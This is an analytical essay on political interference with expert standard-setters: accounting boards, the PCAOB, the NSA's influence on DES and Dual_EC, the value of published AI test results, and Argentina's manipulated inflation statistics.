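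The board tried again in 1967 and in 1971, when Congress stopped it by law. Under the *Revenue Act of 1971*, no taxpayer could be required to use any particular method of accounting for the credit in financial reports under a federal agency's jurisdiction. A company had to disclose its method and apply it consistently.

Here Congress overruled a private board by open statute, which is usually oversight. It said it wanted to encourage companies to modernise and grow, and it didn't make the board present the rule as its own expert view. But financial reports are supposed to show investors how a company is doing, and Congress had changed them to serve a different purpose. If investors needed the disclosure to work out what a company had really earned, the reported profit had become less useful to them.

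The profession replaced the board soon afterwards. The accountants' association had appointed a study group in March 1971, nine months before the Act, so Congress's decision can't have prompted the review. The group's report, AICPA (1972), proposed a Financial Accounting Foundation. The foundation became the parent of a new, more independent body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which began work in 1973.

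### Stock options, 1994 to 2004

A stock option lets an employee buy the company's shares later at a price fixed today. If the share price rises, the employee gains at the other shareholders' expense, but the company pays no cash. Under the rules of the early 1990s, most companies reported no cost for these options. In 1993 the FASB proposed that companies estimate the options' value when granting them and deduct it from profit.

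Technology companies, which paid many of their staff in options, fought the plan. In May 1994 the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a resolution urging the FASB to drop it. The resolution had no legal force, but its sponsor, Senator Joseph Lieberman, also introduced a bill that would have required the SEC to approve every new FASB standard, leaving the board with little more than an advisory role. The SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, urged the board to back down, and later called doing so his biggest mistake in office.

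The board retreated in December 1994. Under the standard it issued in 1995, companies did not have to deduct the cost of options from their profits if they disclosed it in a footnote. In unusually clear evidence that pressure had changed its conclusion, the board explained in the standard that it had settled for disclosure to end a divisive debate, and not because it thought disclosure was the best solution.

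Accounting scandals at Enron and other companies in 2001 and 2002 changed the politics of accounting for stock options, because critics blamed share-based pay for encouraging executives to inflate profits. The FASB put the issue back on its agenda in March 2003. *Why Do Politicians Intervene in Accounting Regulation?* (Bischof, Daske and Sextroh, 2020) describes two House bills that followed. The first would have banned any new rule on options for three years while the SEC studied its economic effects, but it never reached a vote. The second would have required companies to count the cost of options only for their five highest-paid executives. In all, 154 House members co-sponsored at least one of the bills. David Dreier, a co-sponsor of the first, argued for intervening by saying, "This is a public policy issue. This is not an accounting issue."

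The House passed the second bill by 312 to 111 in July 2004, but the Senate never voted on it. In December the FASB issued a standard requiring companies to deduct the cost of options from profit, ten years after it dropped the idea.

The board may have held firm because its funding was safer. Until 2002 its parent foundation had depended partly on donations from companies and audit firms. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed that year in response to the scandals, gave the board income from a compulsory fee on public companies. But the scandals had also made options much harder to defend, and the bill's opponents included the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee. One case isn't enough to separate these causes.

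### The October 2008 amendment to IAS 39

The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), a private body in London, writes the standards that listed companies in the European Union use. The EU adopts them one at a time and can leave out parts it dislikes, which accountants call a "carve-out". It did this with IAS 39, the standard on financial assets such as loans and bonds.

Under IAS 39, a bank that held a bond for trading had to report each change in the bond's market price as a profit or loss, and could not later move the bond to a category where such changes didn't count. American rules allowed such a move in rare circumstances. As prices collapsed in the autumn of 2008, European leaders complained that this put their banks at a disadvantage, and on 7 October the EU's finance ministers called for European banks to get the same treatment from the third quarter. The Accountant reported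 that the IASB acted under pressure from the prospect that the EU would otherwise act alone, possibly with further carve-outs.

The IASB changed the standard on 13 October. It developed the amendment in about a week and published no draft for comment, according to The Philippine Star's *Reclassification of financial assets* (2008), which reproduces an account by the audit firm KPMG. The trustees who oversee the board had allowed it to suspend its normal due process. The European Financial Reporting Advisory Group, which advises the EU on whether to adopt accounting standards, got permission to skip its public consultation and endorsed the amendment the next day (EFRAG's *IAS 39 and IFRS 7 Amendments* (2008)). The European Commission made it law on 15 October, eight days after the ministers' demand.

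The amendment also applied retroactively from 1 July, so in October a bank could reclassify an asset as of a date before the worst of the fall in prices. Suppose a bond was worth €95 million on 1 July and €80 million on 30 September, and the rest of the bank earned €10 million in those three months.

| | Bond kept in trading | Bond reclassified as a loan from 1 July |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from the rest of the bank | €10 million | €10 million |
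| Fall in the bond's price | −€15 million | Not counted |
| Reported result | €5 million loss | €10 million profit |
| Value on the balance sheet | €80 million | About €95 million |
| What a buyer would pay | €80 million | €80 million |

The bank still had to record a loss if it concluded that the borrower wouldn't repay in full. It also had to disclose the reclassification, as IAS Plus' *Amendments to IAS 39 & IFRS 7* (2008) explains, so a careful reader could find much of the missing loss in the notes, though not in the headline profit.

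*Widespread use of the amendment to IAS 39*, by the audit firm Mazars, found that eleven of twelve European banks had used the option to reclassify assets, thereby avoiding €13.5 billion of losses. They moved almost €111 billion out of trading and another €190 billion out of the "available-for-sale" category, where price changes affect a bank's equity but usually not its profit. Twelve banks are too few to show whether weaker banks used the amendment more than strong ones, or what smaller banks did.

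The European complaint had some merit, because a bank in Frankfurt and a bank in New York could hold the same bond and report different profits. In *Reclassification of Financial Assets (Amendments to IAS 39 and IFRS 7)* (2008), the IASB presented the change as a way to bring the two sets of rules closer together while giving investors high-quality information. But its chairman, David Tweedie, told The Accountant that the board wouldn't have made the amendment "had it not been for the crisis". It seems very unlikely that ministers would have demanded it if prices had been rising, since the old rule would then have given European banks higher profits.

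This episode comes the closest of these to government capture. A government threatened to withdraw recognition, the board abandoned its own procedure, and the result hid losses that the standard was meant to reveal. The Commission then announced, in a statement carried by Mondo Visione (2008), that the IASB's approach "fully achieves" the ministers' objectives. The case is not clear-cut, because the ministers asked openly and the United States already had an equivalent rule.

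The IASB's parent foundation later changed its rules so that the board can't skip the public comment period altogether. Under the current rules, the board may cut the period below 30 days only in exceptional circumstances and with the approval of 75% of the trustees.

### A congressional hearing in March 2009

American banks had a similar complaint about fair value accounting, which reports assets at the price they would sell for today. They argued that panic selling had pushed prices far below what their assets were worth. The bailout law of October 2008 allowed the SEC to suspend fair value accounting, but the SEC didn't do so.

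On 12 March 2009 a House subcommittee questioned Robert Herz, the FASB's chairman, and the SEC's chief accountant. Several members pressed them to relax the fair value accounting rules quickly. Bills before the House would have directed the SEC itself to issue guidance or suspend fair value accounting, so the board could expect to lose control of the subject if it refused. Herz later wrote that it seemed clear to him from the start that the discussion wouldn't be neutral.

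The FASB acted three weeks later, within the deadline one of the congressmen had proposed. Its changes let banks avoid some write-downs and made it easier for them to value assets using their own estimates instead of market prices. Unlike the IASB, it asked for public comments first, but allowed only about two weeks for them.

The politicians' reasons for intervening are easier to study here than in most such cases because so many of them spoke about it. Bischof and colleagues collected 503 public statements on fair value accounting made by members of the House between September 2008 and April 2009. Of the 139 members who commented, 134 made only critical statements. The researchers compared the timing of the statements with each member's voting record and campaign donations from the financial industry.

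Researchers found that the members of Congress who criticised fair value accounting had different motives in 2008 and 2009. In the autumn of 2008, many of the critics were conservatives who wanted an alternative to spending public money on banks. Of the 117 members who criticised it then, 81% voted against the first version of the bailout, compared with 42% of the others. By the spring of 2009, Congress had passed the bailout and these conservatives had dropped out of the debate. Donations from the financial industry were then a much stronger predictor of who took part. The researchers caution that donations don't prove that anyone bought a vote, but their findings suggest that the hearing that moved the FASB was closer to industry capture through Congress than to a government pursuing its own ends.

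### Did the politicians correct a harmful rule?

The politicians may have been right to step in, whatever their motives. When a bank writes down an asset, it can lose regulatory capital, the cushion against losses that its supervisors require. It may then have to sell other assets to stay above the minimum. If many banks do this at once, prices fall further, and every bank that holds similar assets has to write them down again. By 2008, several economists had published models of this kind of spiral. If such a spiral was happening, an accounting rule was making the crisis worse, and people outside finance would lose their jobs because of it. An independent board that answers mainly to investors might give too little weight to those job losses.

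The evidence that this happened on a large scale is weak, though. The bailout law had also ordered the SEC to study the question. Its staff reported in December 2008 that fair value accounting didn't appear to have played a meaningful part in that year's bank failures, and advised against suspending it. Badertscher, Burks and Easton found in *A Convenient Scapegoat?* (2012) that during the crisis, write-downs to market value had little effect on American banks' regulatory capital, and that there was no industry-wide surge in sales of securities. Bischof and colleagues remark that fair value accounting drew political attention even though there was little reliable evidence on its effects.

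It is also hard to credit the FASB's changes with the recovery that followed. American share prices had reached their lowest point on 9 March, three days before the hearing, and the government was meanwhile testing the largest banks and preparing to support them. The changes probably helped banks' shareholders, because a bank that reports fewer losses is less likely to fall below its minimum capital and face intervention, but this doesn't show that the economy gained.

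Even if the spiral was real, governments could have addressed it without changing banks' accounts. Bank supervisors decide which losses count against a bank's capital, so they could have temporarily let banks exclude some market losses from that calculation while investors still saw them in the reported profit. Likewise, a government could give a developer more time after a failed safety test without changing the result.

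### A board with its own income

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) was designed to withstand pressure from auditors rather than from governments. Before 2002, American auditors largely supervised one another. After Enron's auditor approved the company's misleading accounts, Congress created the PCAOB through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as a non-profit corporation that registers audit firms, sets auditing standards, inspects the firms' work and disciplines them.

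A compulsory accounting support fee funds the board. Public companies pay it roughly in proportion to their size, and Congress later extended it to brokers and dealers. The board therefore doesn't have to ask audit firms for donations or Congress for an annual appropriation, and a company that dislikes an inspection can't withhold its share.

But Congress gave the SEC considerable control. The SEC appoints the board's five members and must approve its rules, its budget and the fee. Originally the SEC could remove a member only for good cause, such as wilful abuse of authority, and members served staggered five-year terms so that no administration would normally choose them all at once.

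The board had criticised a small Nevada audit firm, which challenged this arrangement together with a campaign group, the Free Enterprise Fund. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court held by 5 to 4 that the board's members had too much protection from removal. SEC commissioners could remove them only for cause, and everyone in the case assumed that the president could remove the commissioners only for cause. The Court said that these two layers of protection left the president unable to hold the board to account. It struck out the members' protection and left the rest of the law in force, so the fee survived and the SEC could now dismiss any member at will. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the commissioners probably have no protection either.

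The board's private label did not affect this result. The Act says the PCAOB is not a government agency, but both sides agreed that it was part of the government for constitutional purposes because it exercises public power over audit firms.

### New administrations, new members

The SEC has since replaced the PCAOB's leaders under both parties. In December 2017, under chairman Jay Clayton, who now leads the Super Intelligence Force, it named five new members at once. In June 2021, under a Democratic chairman, it removed the PCAOB's chairman, William Duhnke, and invited applications for all five seats. The SEC's two Republican commissioners objected that the decision was hasty and warned that staggered terms would mean nothing if every new administration replaced the board.

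The next change of administration largely bore them out. Duhnke's successor, Erica Williams, left in July 2025, reportedly because the SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins, had asked her to resign. On 30 January 2026 the SEC appointed a new chairman and three new members, keeping only George Botic, the acting chairman, according to Newsfile's *SEC Appoints New Chairman and Board Members to PCAOB* (2026). Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*, a law firm's summary, says that the SEC removed four of the five members, but the SEC's announcement names only three who were leaving. The fourth new appointee presumably filled Williams's vacant seat.

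The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent forty years at Ernst & Young, one of the firms the board inspects. He knows how audits work, but his appointment also raises the older concern that the industry could capture the board. Another new member, Mark Calabria, came from the White House's budget office.

A week earlier the SEC had approved cutting the PCAOB's budget by 9.4% to $362.1 million, its accounting support fee by 18.4% to $306 million, its chairman's pay by 52% and the other board members' pay by 42% (Newsfile's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee*, 2026). The board had proposed the cuts itself after pressure from the SEC, and expected to lose 47 of its 864 positions during the year (Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move*).

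The pay cuts are hard to call retaliation, because Atkins had objected to the board's salaries before the recent board made any findings. As an SEC commissioner in the 2000s, when the board's chairman was about to earn $654,353, he showed a chart comparing the salaries with pay at non-profits and government agencies, a comparison that outsiders could check.

Other changes in 2026 could matter more than pay. In March the SEC advertised jobs in a new group that would investigate breaches of auditing standards. The National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) infers that the SEC may be taking over as the main enforcer against auditors, though the SEC hasn't said so. The SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, did give a practical reason for reviewing how the two bodies divide this work. He said audit firms drag out PCAOB investigations to delay bad publicity, because the PCAOB must keep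 them secret until they end. The SEC has no such rule. If the SEC does take over, the PCAOB will keep its name and its inspectors but lose much of its ability to punish the violations they find.

Logothetis has also reopened QC 1000, a standard that the previous board adopted to govern the systems audit firms use to check the quality of their own work. After the board delayed the standard, he told the staff to seek comments on which requirements might be unnecessary, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities* (2026). In August the board planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to Cohn's *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (2026).

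These decisions all favour lighter supervision of auditors, but an administration may choose that policy. The board has also become more open in one respect, by taking public comments on its agendas for the first time before it updated them in October (Hagy (2026), in *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period*). It would look more like capture if inspectors found serious failures at a large firm and the board kept the failures out of its published reports.

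### What the compulsory fees protected

The fees protected both boards from the people they regulate. Before 2002, a company angry with the FASB could stop donating to its parent foundation, but companies lost that leverage just before the second fight over stock options. The fees also spare the boards the annual struggle over appropriations, in which one hostile committee chairman can do a lot of damage. Even after the 2026 cuts, the PCAOB has about 36 times the budget of the American AI institute, which Congress funds.

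Compulsory fees gave much less protection from the government. The SEC could reduce the PCAOB's fee without anyone else's consent, because the law that makes companies pay also requires the SEC to approve the amount every year. Atkins argues that the fee should be closely controlled because it is compulsory. When he announced the 2026 budget, he said that the fee works like a tax on public companies and brokers, and that the SEC's oversight is a check on the board's considerable power.

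A fee also cannot protect a board from the threat of legislation. The FASB had received income from a compulsory fee for about six years when Herz appeared before the House subcommittee in March 2009, and it still changed its rules within three weeks. Nobody had threatened its budget, but members of Congress had threatened its authority over accounting standards, which the fee did not protect.

Congress came close to abolishing the PCAOB in 2025. In May the House passed a budget bill that would have ended the board's fee and moved its duties to the SEC. Supporters argued that the two bodies duplicated each other's work. In June the Senate's parliamentarian advised that the provision broke the rule that limits such bills to budgetary matters, and the Senate left it out. Congress could still fold the board into the SEC through an ordinary bill, but that bill would normally need 60 votes in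 the Senate to overcome a filibuster.

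## What did the NSA's part in cryptographic standards do to them?

The NSA gave NIST its advice on cryptographic standards largely in secret, whereas the politicians who pressed the accounting boards mostly did so in public, where anyone could judge their reasons. Cryptographic standards specify how to scramble data so that only someone with the right key can read it, and banks, browsers and governments around the world rely on them. The NSA both protects the American government's communications and intercepts other people's, so it can gain from a strong standard or from a weak one. In the 1970s, one standard was made more resistant to a method of attack that was still secret, after the NSA advised on it. A standard from the 2000s very probably contained a back door, and in both cases outsiders had to wait years for good evidence.

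### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1973 and 1974 the National Bureau of Standards, NIST's name until 1988, asked for proposals for a cipher to protect unclassified government data. IBM submitted one developed from its earlier cipher, Lucifer. The Bureau asked the NSA to evaluate it and adopted it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

IBM didn't explain how it had chosen the S-boxes, eight lookup tables that do the most important part of the scrambling. At a workshop in September 1977, participants complained that they couldn't fully assess the cipher without the design criteria. IBM replied that the NSA had learned something sensitive while testing the cipher and had asked IBM not to discuss it, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978). Many people suspected a hidden weakness.

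IBM was in fact hiding a strength. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, revealed that IBM's team, of which he was a member, had known since about 1974 of a powerful attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets the target machine to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. The cipher combines both messages with the same key bits, so the key drops out when the attacker compares them:

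(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

Here a and b are pieces of the two messages, k is a piece of the key, and ⊕ means comparing bit by bit. The attacker can therefore predict, without knowing the key, how the difference will probably change over the cipher's 16 rounds. A pair that ends with the predicted difference reveals information about the key.

IBM chose the S-boxes to make these predictions fail. Given the difference going into an S-box, the attacker has at most a one in four chance of guessing the difference coming out. IBM also arranged the cipher so that an attack must pass through at least 1.6 S-boxes per round on average. Over the 12 rounds that matter, the attacker must guess right about 19 times in a row. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, who rediscovered the technique and published it in 1990, estimated that breaking DES this way would take about 160 trillion chosen messages.

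Lucifer had a 128-bit key and IBM first proposed 64 bits for DES, but the final version has 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker has to try, so going from 64 to 56 made a brute-force search 256 times easier. The Senate committee's staff found that the NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient". According to a passage quoted in an old encyclopedia article archived by SolarSPELL, the NSA wanted 48 bits and settled for 56.

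The key length was public, so outsiders knew at once that it was short and argued only about how much that mattered. Most participants at a 1976 workshop thought that a machine costing $10 million to $12 million would take several years to build and could then try every key in six months to ten years. One scientist predicted that by 1990 a $72 million machine would need only a day. In 1978 the Senate staff reported that most scientists they consulted expected DES to be adequate for at least five to ten years, which was about right. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a DES key in less than three days.

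Outsiders could not confirm the benefit of the S-boxes until Biham and Shamir published their attack, 13 years after the Bureau adopted the standard. IBM gave its own explanation four years later. The Senate staff had already concluded in 1978 that the NSA did not tamper with the design, but based this on a classified study that cryptographers couldn't check.

It still isn't clear how much of the strengthening was the NSA's work. Coppersmith credits IBM's team and mentions only "technical advice" from the agency. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence says the NSA "indirectly assisted" with the S-boxes, while according to the passage archived by SolarSPELL, it worked closely with IBM to strengthen them. It would have suited the NSA well to have a cipher that resisted everything except brute force, with a key short enough for a very rich agency to search. Nobody has proved that this was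 the aim, and a shorter key also made DES easier to build into the chips of the time.

### Two points on a curve

Encryption needs random numbers, because an attacker who can predict a computer's keys doesn't have to break the cipher. Computers collect a little true randomness and stretch it with a formula called a pseudorandom number generator. The generator keeps a secret number, called its state, and uses it to compute each output and then the next state. Some outputs become secret keys, but others are sent unencrypted over the internet, so seeing one output must not help anyone predict the next.

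Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual_EC) was one of four random number generators in a standard that NIST published in 2006. It uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for adding them. Adding P to itself s times gives the point sP. A computer can do this quickly even when s is very large, but nobody knows a practical way to find s from P and sP.

If the current state is s, the generator outputs the horizontal coordinate of sQ, minus a few bits, and the horizontal coordinate of sP becomes the next state. Now suppose that someone knows a number d such that P = dQ. They see the output, reconstruct the point sQ and multiply it by d:

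d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

This gives them the next state, from which they can compute everything the generator will produce until it takes in fresh randomness. Leaving out 16 bits adds little protection, because a computer can try all 65,536 possibilities.

Such a d always exists, so what matters is whether anyone knows it. A designer who picks a secret number and multiplies P by it to get Q can easily work out d. If the designer gets Q from a random procedure that others can repeat, nobody knows d. NIST did not state in the standard where Q came from.

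### How Dual_EC became a standard

The NSA had supplied both the generator and the points. NIST was developing the standard with X9, a private American committee that writes standards for the financial industry. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reproduces October 2004 emails in which John Kelsey of NIST asked Don Johnson, an industry cryptographer on the project, where Q came from. Johnson answered that Q was in essence the public key for "some random private key". Anyone who has that private key can open the back door. He added that there was another way to generate Q, but that the NSA had "kyboshed" the idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey wrote in 2014 that he hadn't understood at the time why this was significant.

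Two cryptographers at the company Certicom had found the attack by January 2005, and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported it to the committee that year, according to Kelsey. The NSA responded that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and that devices already used them. NIST added instructions for users who wanted to generate their own points, but it recommended against doing so and would certify only products that used the NSA's points.

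In March 2006 the Norwegian cryptographer Kristian Gjøsteen showed that Dual_EC's output was slightly biased, and two researchers in Eindhoven improved on his result in May. The obvious fix was to discard more bits of each output, which would also have closed the back door. The NSA said no fix was needed. NIST accepted this and published the standard in June with the bias intact.

In 2003, a committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission had a draft international standard on random numbers that did not include Dual_EC, and 19 of the 24 countries that voted had approved it. The American delegation objected to the whole draft and attached a 153-page replacement that included Dual_EC. The version published in 2005 also included Dual_EC.

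Ferguson and his colleague Dan Shumow made the danger widely known at a conference in August 2007. In their slides, *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, they described replacing Q with a point of their own and finding that 32 bytes of output always identified the generator's state. They said they were not accusing NIST of planting a back door and did not know whether the designer knew the secret number. Schneier's *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* brought the problem to a general audience that November. NIST wrote to him that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret number, and kept Dual_EC in the standard.

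Most cryptographers assumed that nobody would use Dual_EC because it was slow and suspect. In September 2013 the New York Times, the Guardian and ProPublica reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described an NSA programme to weaken commercial encryption. The Times wrote that classified memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the flaw in Dual_EC. Within days NIST recommended against using the generator, and in April 2014 it removed it from a revised draft of the standard.

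It then emerged that Dual_EC was the default generator in BSAFE, a widely sold software library from the security company RSA. On 19 September, RSA told its customers to stop using the default, as *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013) noted that day. In December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual_EC the default. RSA denied that it had agreed to use a generator it knew to be flawed.

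Bernstein and colleagues also describe tests of how well the back door would work against TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. The testers didn't know the real d, so they put their own points into each piece of software. With 16 processors, they broke a connection secured by one version of BSAFE in under three seconds and one secured by another version in about an hour.

No outsider has shown that the NSA has d, so the case against the agency is circumstantial. Richard George, a former technical director there, said in 2014 that the NSA wanted Dual_EC in the standard only for its own use and expected nobody else to choose something so slow. His account is hard to reconcile with the reported payment to RSA, or with the refusal to let Johnson discuss a safer Q. If the NSA did keep d, this is the clearest example of government capture among the cases so far. The agency would have turned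 a standard for protecting information into a means of reading it, without the knowledge of the scientific body that issued the standard.

### What NIST's advisers found

In 2014 NIST asked its Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology (VCAT), a group of outside advisers, to review how it made cryptographic standards. The committee recruited seven experts, who each wrote a report. According to FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014), the committee adopted its own report unanimously.

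The individual reports, published with VCAT's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), are franker than the committee's four pages of conclusions. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, thought it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a back door in Dual_EC. He found that NIST had "deferred extensively" to the agency on both the bias and the choice of points. Steve Lipner of Microsoft was more cautious and saw no clear sign that NIST or the NSA had deliberately weakened the generator. But he also found that NIST's records were so poor that it struggled to document who had decided what, or why.

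NIST had no elliptic curve specialist on staff at the time. In a draft of the X9 standard, Kelsey had written a note asking "one of the NSA guys" to check his section on Dual_EC because he had reached the limit of his competence. NIST's staff were also short of time and spent it on the generators they understood.

Lack of expertise doesn't explain everything, though. NIST could have prevented the back door without finding it, by generating a new Q in public and recommending that one instead, which Felten says would have been easy. NIST staff told the reviewers that they had asked themselves whether there was a back door, when they should have asked whether to standardise a generator that could have one.

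The reviewers also looked at NIST's formal relationship with the NSA, which federal law requires it to consult. Under a 1989 agreement, either agency could refer a dispute over a security technique to the secretaries of defense and commerce, and NIST could not act until the dispute was resolved. Felten thought this might have amounted to an NSA veto. A 2010 agreement dropped the provision but kept a joint group that reviewed NIST's techniques before publication.

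VCAT said that NIST must be able to assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary, either with its own staff or with help from outside cryptographers. It recommended hiring more experts, documenting decisions openly and holding public competitions for new standards where appropriate. It also wanted NIST's leaders to ask for changes to the requirement to consult the NSA where it hindered independent work, though it did not tell NIST to stop listening to the agency.

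### What NIST changed

NIST rewrote its process and finalised it in March 2016, after two rounds of public comment. In an earlier reply to the committee, NIST (2015) promised to publish all comments on its drafts, including the NSA's, unless the law clearly prohibited it. It also said that it now required its standards to acknowledge everything the NSA had contributed or written. The 2006 standard had named only two NIST employees as its authors.

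NIST also created an appeals procedure and directed another $6 million to its work on cryptography. It said it intended to hold open competitions where experts had not yet agreed on the best approach. It had already held one to replace DES, and had chosen a design by two Belgian cryptographers as the Advanced Encryption Standard.

Some of these safeguards have gaps. The appeals procedure covers only whether NIST followed its process, so a cryptographer couldn't use it to argue that a standard is unsafe. If the NSA classified its advice, NIST couldn't legally publish it, and NIST promised only its best effort to disclose what it could. NIST also still had a legal duty to consult the NSA.

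The extra expertise and the open competitions probably matter more than the new disclosure rules. In a competition, rival designers have a strong incentive to attack each other's work, and a constant that nobody can explain would count against a proposal from the start.

### Knowledge that nobody else had

The best argument for involving the NSA is that it knew things no civilian agency could have found out. In the 1970s American universities did little work on cryptography, and the National Science Foundation regarded the NSA as the only part of the government with competent expertise. Lipner reports that Lucifer's original S-boxes were much weaker against differential cryptanalysis than those of DES. If the Bureau had refused all classified advice, it might have approved a cipher that looked stronger because of its longer key but was actually weaker. The NSA also suggested an improvement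 to a later NIST standard, the Secure Hash Algorithm.

This argument was much weaker by the time of Dual_EC. Civilian cryptographers had found the possible back door before NIST published its draft in December 2005, and they demonstrated the bias within about three months of publication. NIST could consult people able to check the NSA's advice, but it gave their objections too little weight. IBM's own knowledge of differential cryptanalysis also suggests that the NSA's lead in the 1970s was smaller than it looked.

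Felten argues that attackers other than the NSA might exploit the suspected back door in Dual_EC. It therefore wasn't the kind that some people think worth having, which only the NSA could use. An attack on Juniper Networks supported his point. In 2015 the company disclosed that someone had tampered with the software in its firewalls, which used Dual_EC. Researchers found that the intruder had replaced Juniper's Q with a different one, presumably to read traffic that passed through the firewalls.

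The two cases suggest that a standards body can't tell whether a security agency's advice is helpful or harmful unless it can check it. To outsiders, the good S-boxes of 1977 and the bad points of 2006 were both unexplained numbers from a secretive source. The same worry applies to the NSA's part in testing AI models under Executive Order 14409. That doesn't mean the body should refuse the advice. Lipner suggests that where NIST relies on a classified evaluation, it should also publish an unclassified one that reaches a consistent result, so that others can test the reasoning.

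### Simon and Speck

The NSA's reputation affected its later proposals, including ones in which nobody has found a back door. In June 2013, the month of the first Snowden stories, the agency published two families of ciphers called Simon and Speck. They were fast, simple, and meant for devices with little computing power, such as sensors and electronic tags. American delegates proposed them to the international committee that had adopted Dual_EC.

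Delegates from several countries, including close American allies such as Germany, Japan and Israel, resisted for years. They wanted to know how the NSA had chosen the designs and what attacks it had tried on them, and many found its answers inadequate. The agency withdrew the weaker versions to save the rest, but in April 2018 the delegates rejected both families.

Nobody had published a practical attack on the full versions of Simon and Speck, and the delegates may have turned down good designs. A separate ISO committee accepted both ciphers for use in radio tags later that year, though. The delegates could not tell whether the ciphers were more like DES or more like Dual_EC, and after 2013 many of them no longer trusted the NSA's assurances.

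## What does the public lose when a government replaces or silences its experts?

Test results become less useful once people distrust their source, as the NSA's assurances about Simon and Speck did. A hypothetical example shows how much less useful they become when officials interfere with some of them.

### The arithmetic of a missing warning

Suppose an institute tests 1,000 AI models, of which 200 are dangerous. The test flags 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones.

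| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 80 | 260 |
| Passed | 20 | 720 | 740 |

If the institute publishes every result honestly, a model that passes has a 2.7% chance of being dangerous (20 out of 740), and a model that is flagged has a 69% chance (180 out of 260).

Now suppose that officials rewrite half of all flags as passes. This adds 90 dangerous models and 40 safe ones to the passes, and the chance that a "passed" model is dangerous becomes

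(20 + 90) / (740 + 130) = 110 / 870 = 12.6%

A hospital might buy a model only if the chance that it is dangerous is below 5%. If the hospital doesn't know about the rewriting, it chooses from 870 models that passed, 110 of them dangerous. If it does know, it can't rely on a pass, so it rejects all 870, including the 760 safe ones.

Withholding bad results has a different effect from rewriting them. Suppose officials withhold half of the flags but rewrite nothing, and the public knows that the institute tested every model. Of the 130 models with no published result, 90 are dangerous. That is 69%, the same share as among models with published flags, so anyone who does this calculation can treat a missing result as a flag and loses no information.

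Officials can hide dangerous results much more effectively if nobody knows which models the institute tested. Suppose it tests a random half of the 1,000 models and withholds half of its flags. The models without a published result are 500 untested ones, 100 of them dangerous, and 65 with withheld flags, 45 of them dangerous. The chance that one of these models is dangerous is 145 out of 565, or about 26%, hardly more than the 20% people would have assumed without any testing. This is a good reason to publish the list of tested models even when the results have to stay secret.

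### Why silence usually reads as bad news

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out the general argument in separate papers in 1981. In a simple example, five sellers have verified quality scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. If they all keep quiet, a buyer assumes that each is worth the average, 50. The sellers with 90 and 70 lose by this, so they disclose their scores. The average of the remaining three is 30, so the seller with 50 now gains by disclosing, and then the seller with 30 does too. Only the worst seller stays silent, and the buyer can infer from the silence that its score is the lowest.

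The argument holds only if buyers know that the sellers have scores, nobody can fake a score, and sellers can disclose their scores easily and are allowed to. If the government bans all reports, the seller with a score of 90 can't disclose it either, and the buyer keeps assuming 50. In the AI model example, a total ban leaves the estimated chance of danger at the original 20% for every model, as if the institute had never tested anything.

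A government that wants to hide one bad model therefore does better to stop all reports than to withhold only the bad ones. A general halt, like the one officials reportedly ordered for CAISI's evaluations, also looks more even-handed. But the halt doesn't prevent developers with safe models from paying someone else to test them, or outsiders from doing their own measurements. How much the public loses depends on whether these substitutes exist and whether the government allows them to operate.

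### Argentina's inflation figures

Argentina's government tried rewriting its inflation figures after price controls and subsidies failed to bring down annual inflation, which had passed 12% in 2006. According to Cavallo (2021), in *Real Time Inflation Measurement*, officials first tried to find out which shops the national statistics institute, INDEC, was sampling. In January 2007 the government took direct control of INDEC and fired the people responsible for the consumer price index. Official inflation for 2007 stayed below 9.7%, while expected inflation, as measured by surveys, reached 30% by the end of the year.

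Surveys of expectations can't show what prices did. Alberto Cavallo, an economist then at MIT, measured prices directly. In Cavallo (2013), in *Online and Official Price Indexes*, he describes software that visited the website of Argentina's largest supermarket chain every day from October 2007 to March 2011 and recorded the price of everything on sale. For each category of goods, such as milk, he took the geometric average of the day's price changes:

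R = (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

Here r is a product's price today divided by its price yesterday, and n is the number of products in the category. He multiplied the daily changes together to get an index for the category, then combined the categories using the official weights. He compared the result with the official index for the same kinds of goods, mainly food, drink and household products.

He did the same in four other countries to check the method. These are some of the average annual rates:

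| Country | Online prices | Official figures |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 20.14% | 8.38% |
| Chile | 3.00% | 3.19% |
| Venezuela | 27.43% | 29.38% |

In Brazil and Colombia, online prices and the official price index rose at similar rates. In Argentina, online prices more than doubled in three and a half years, while the official index rose 35%.

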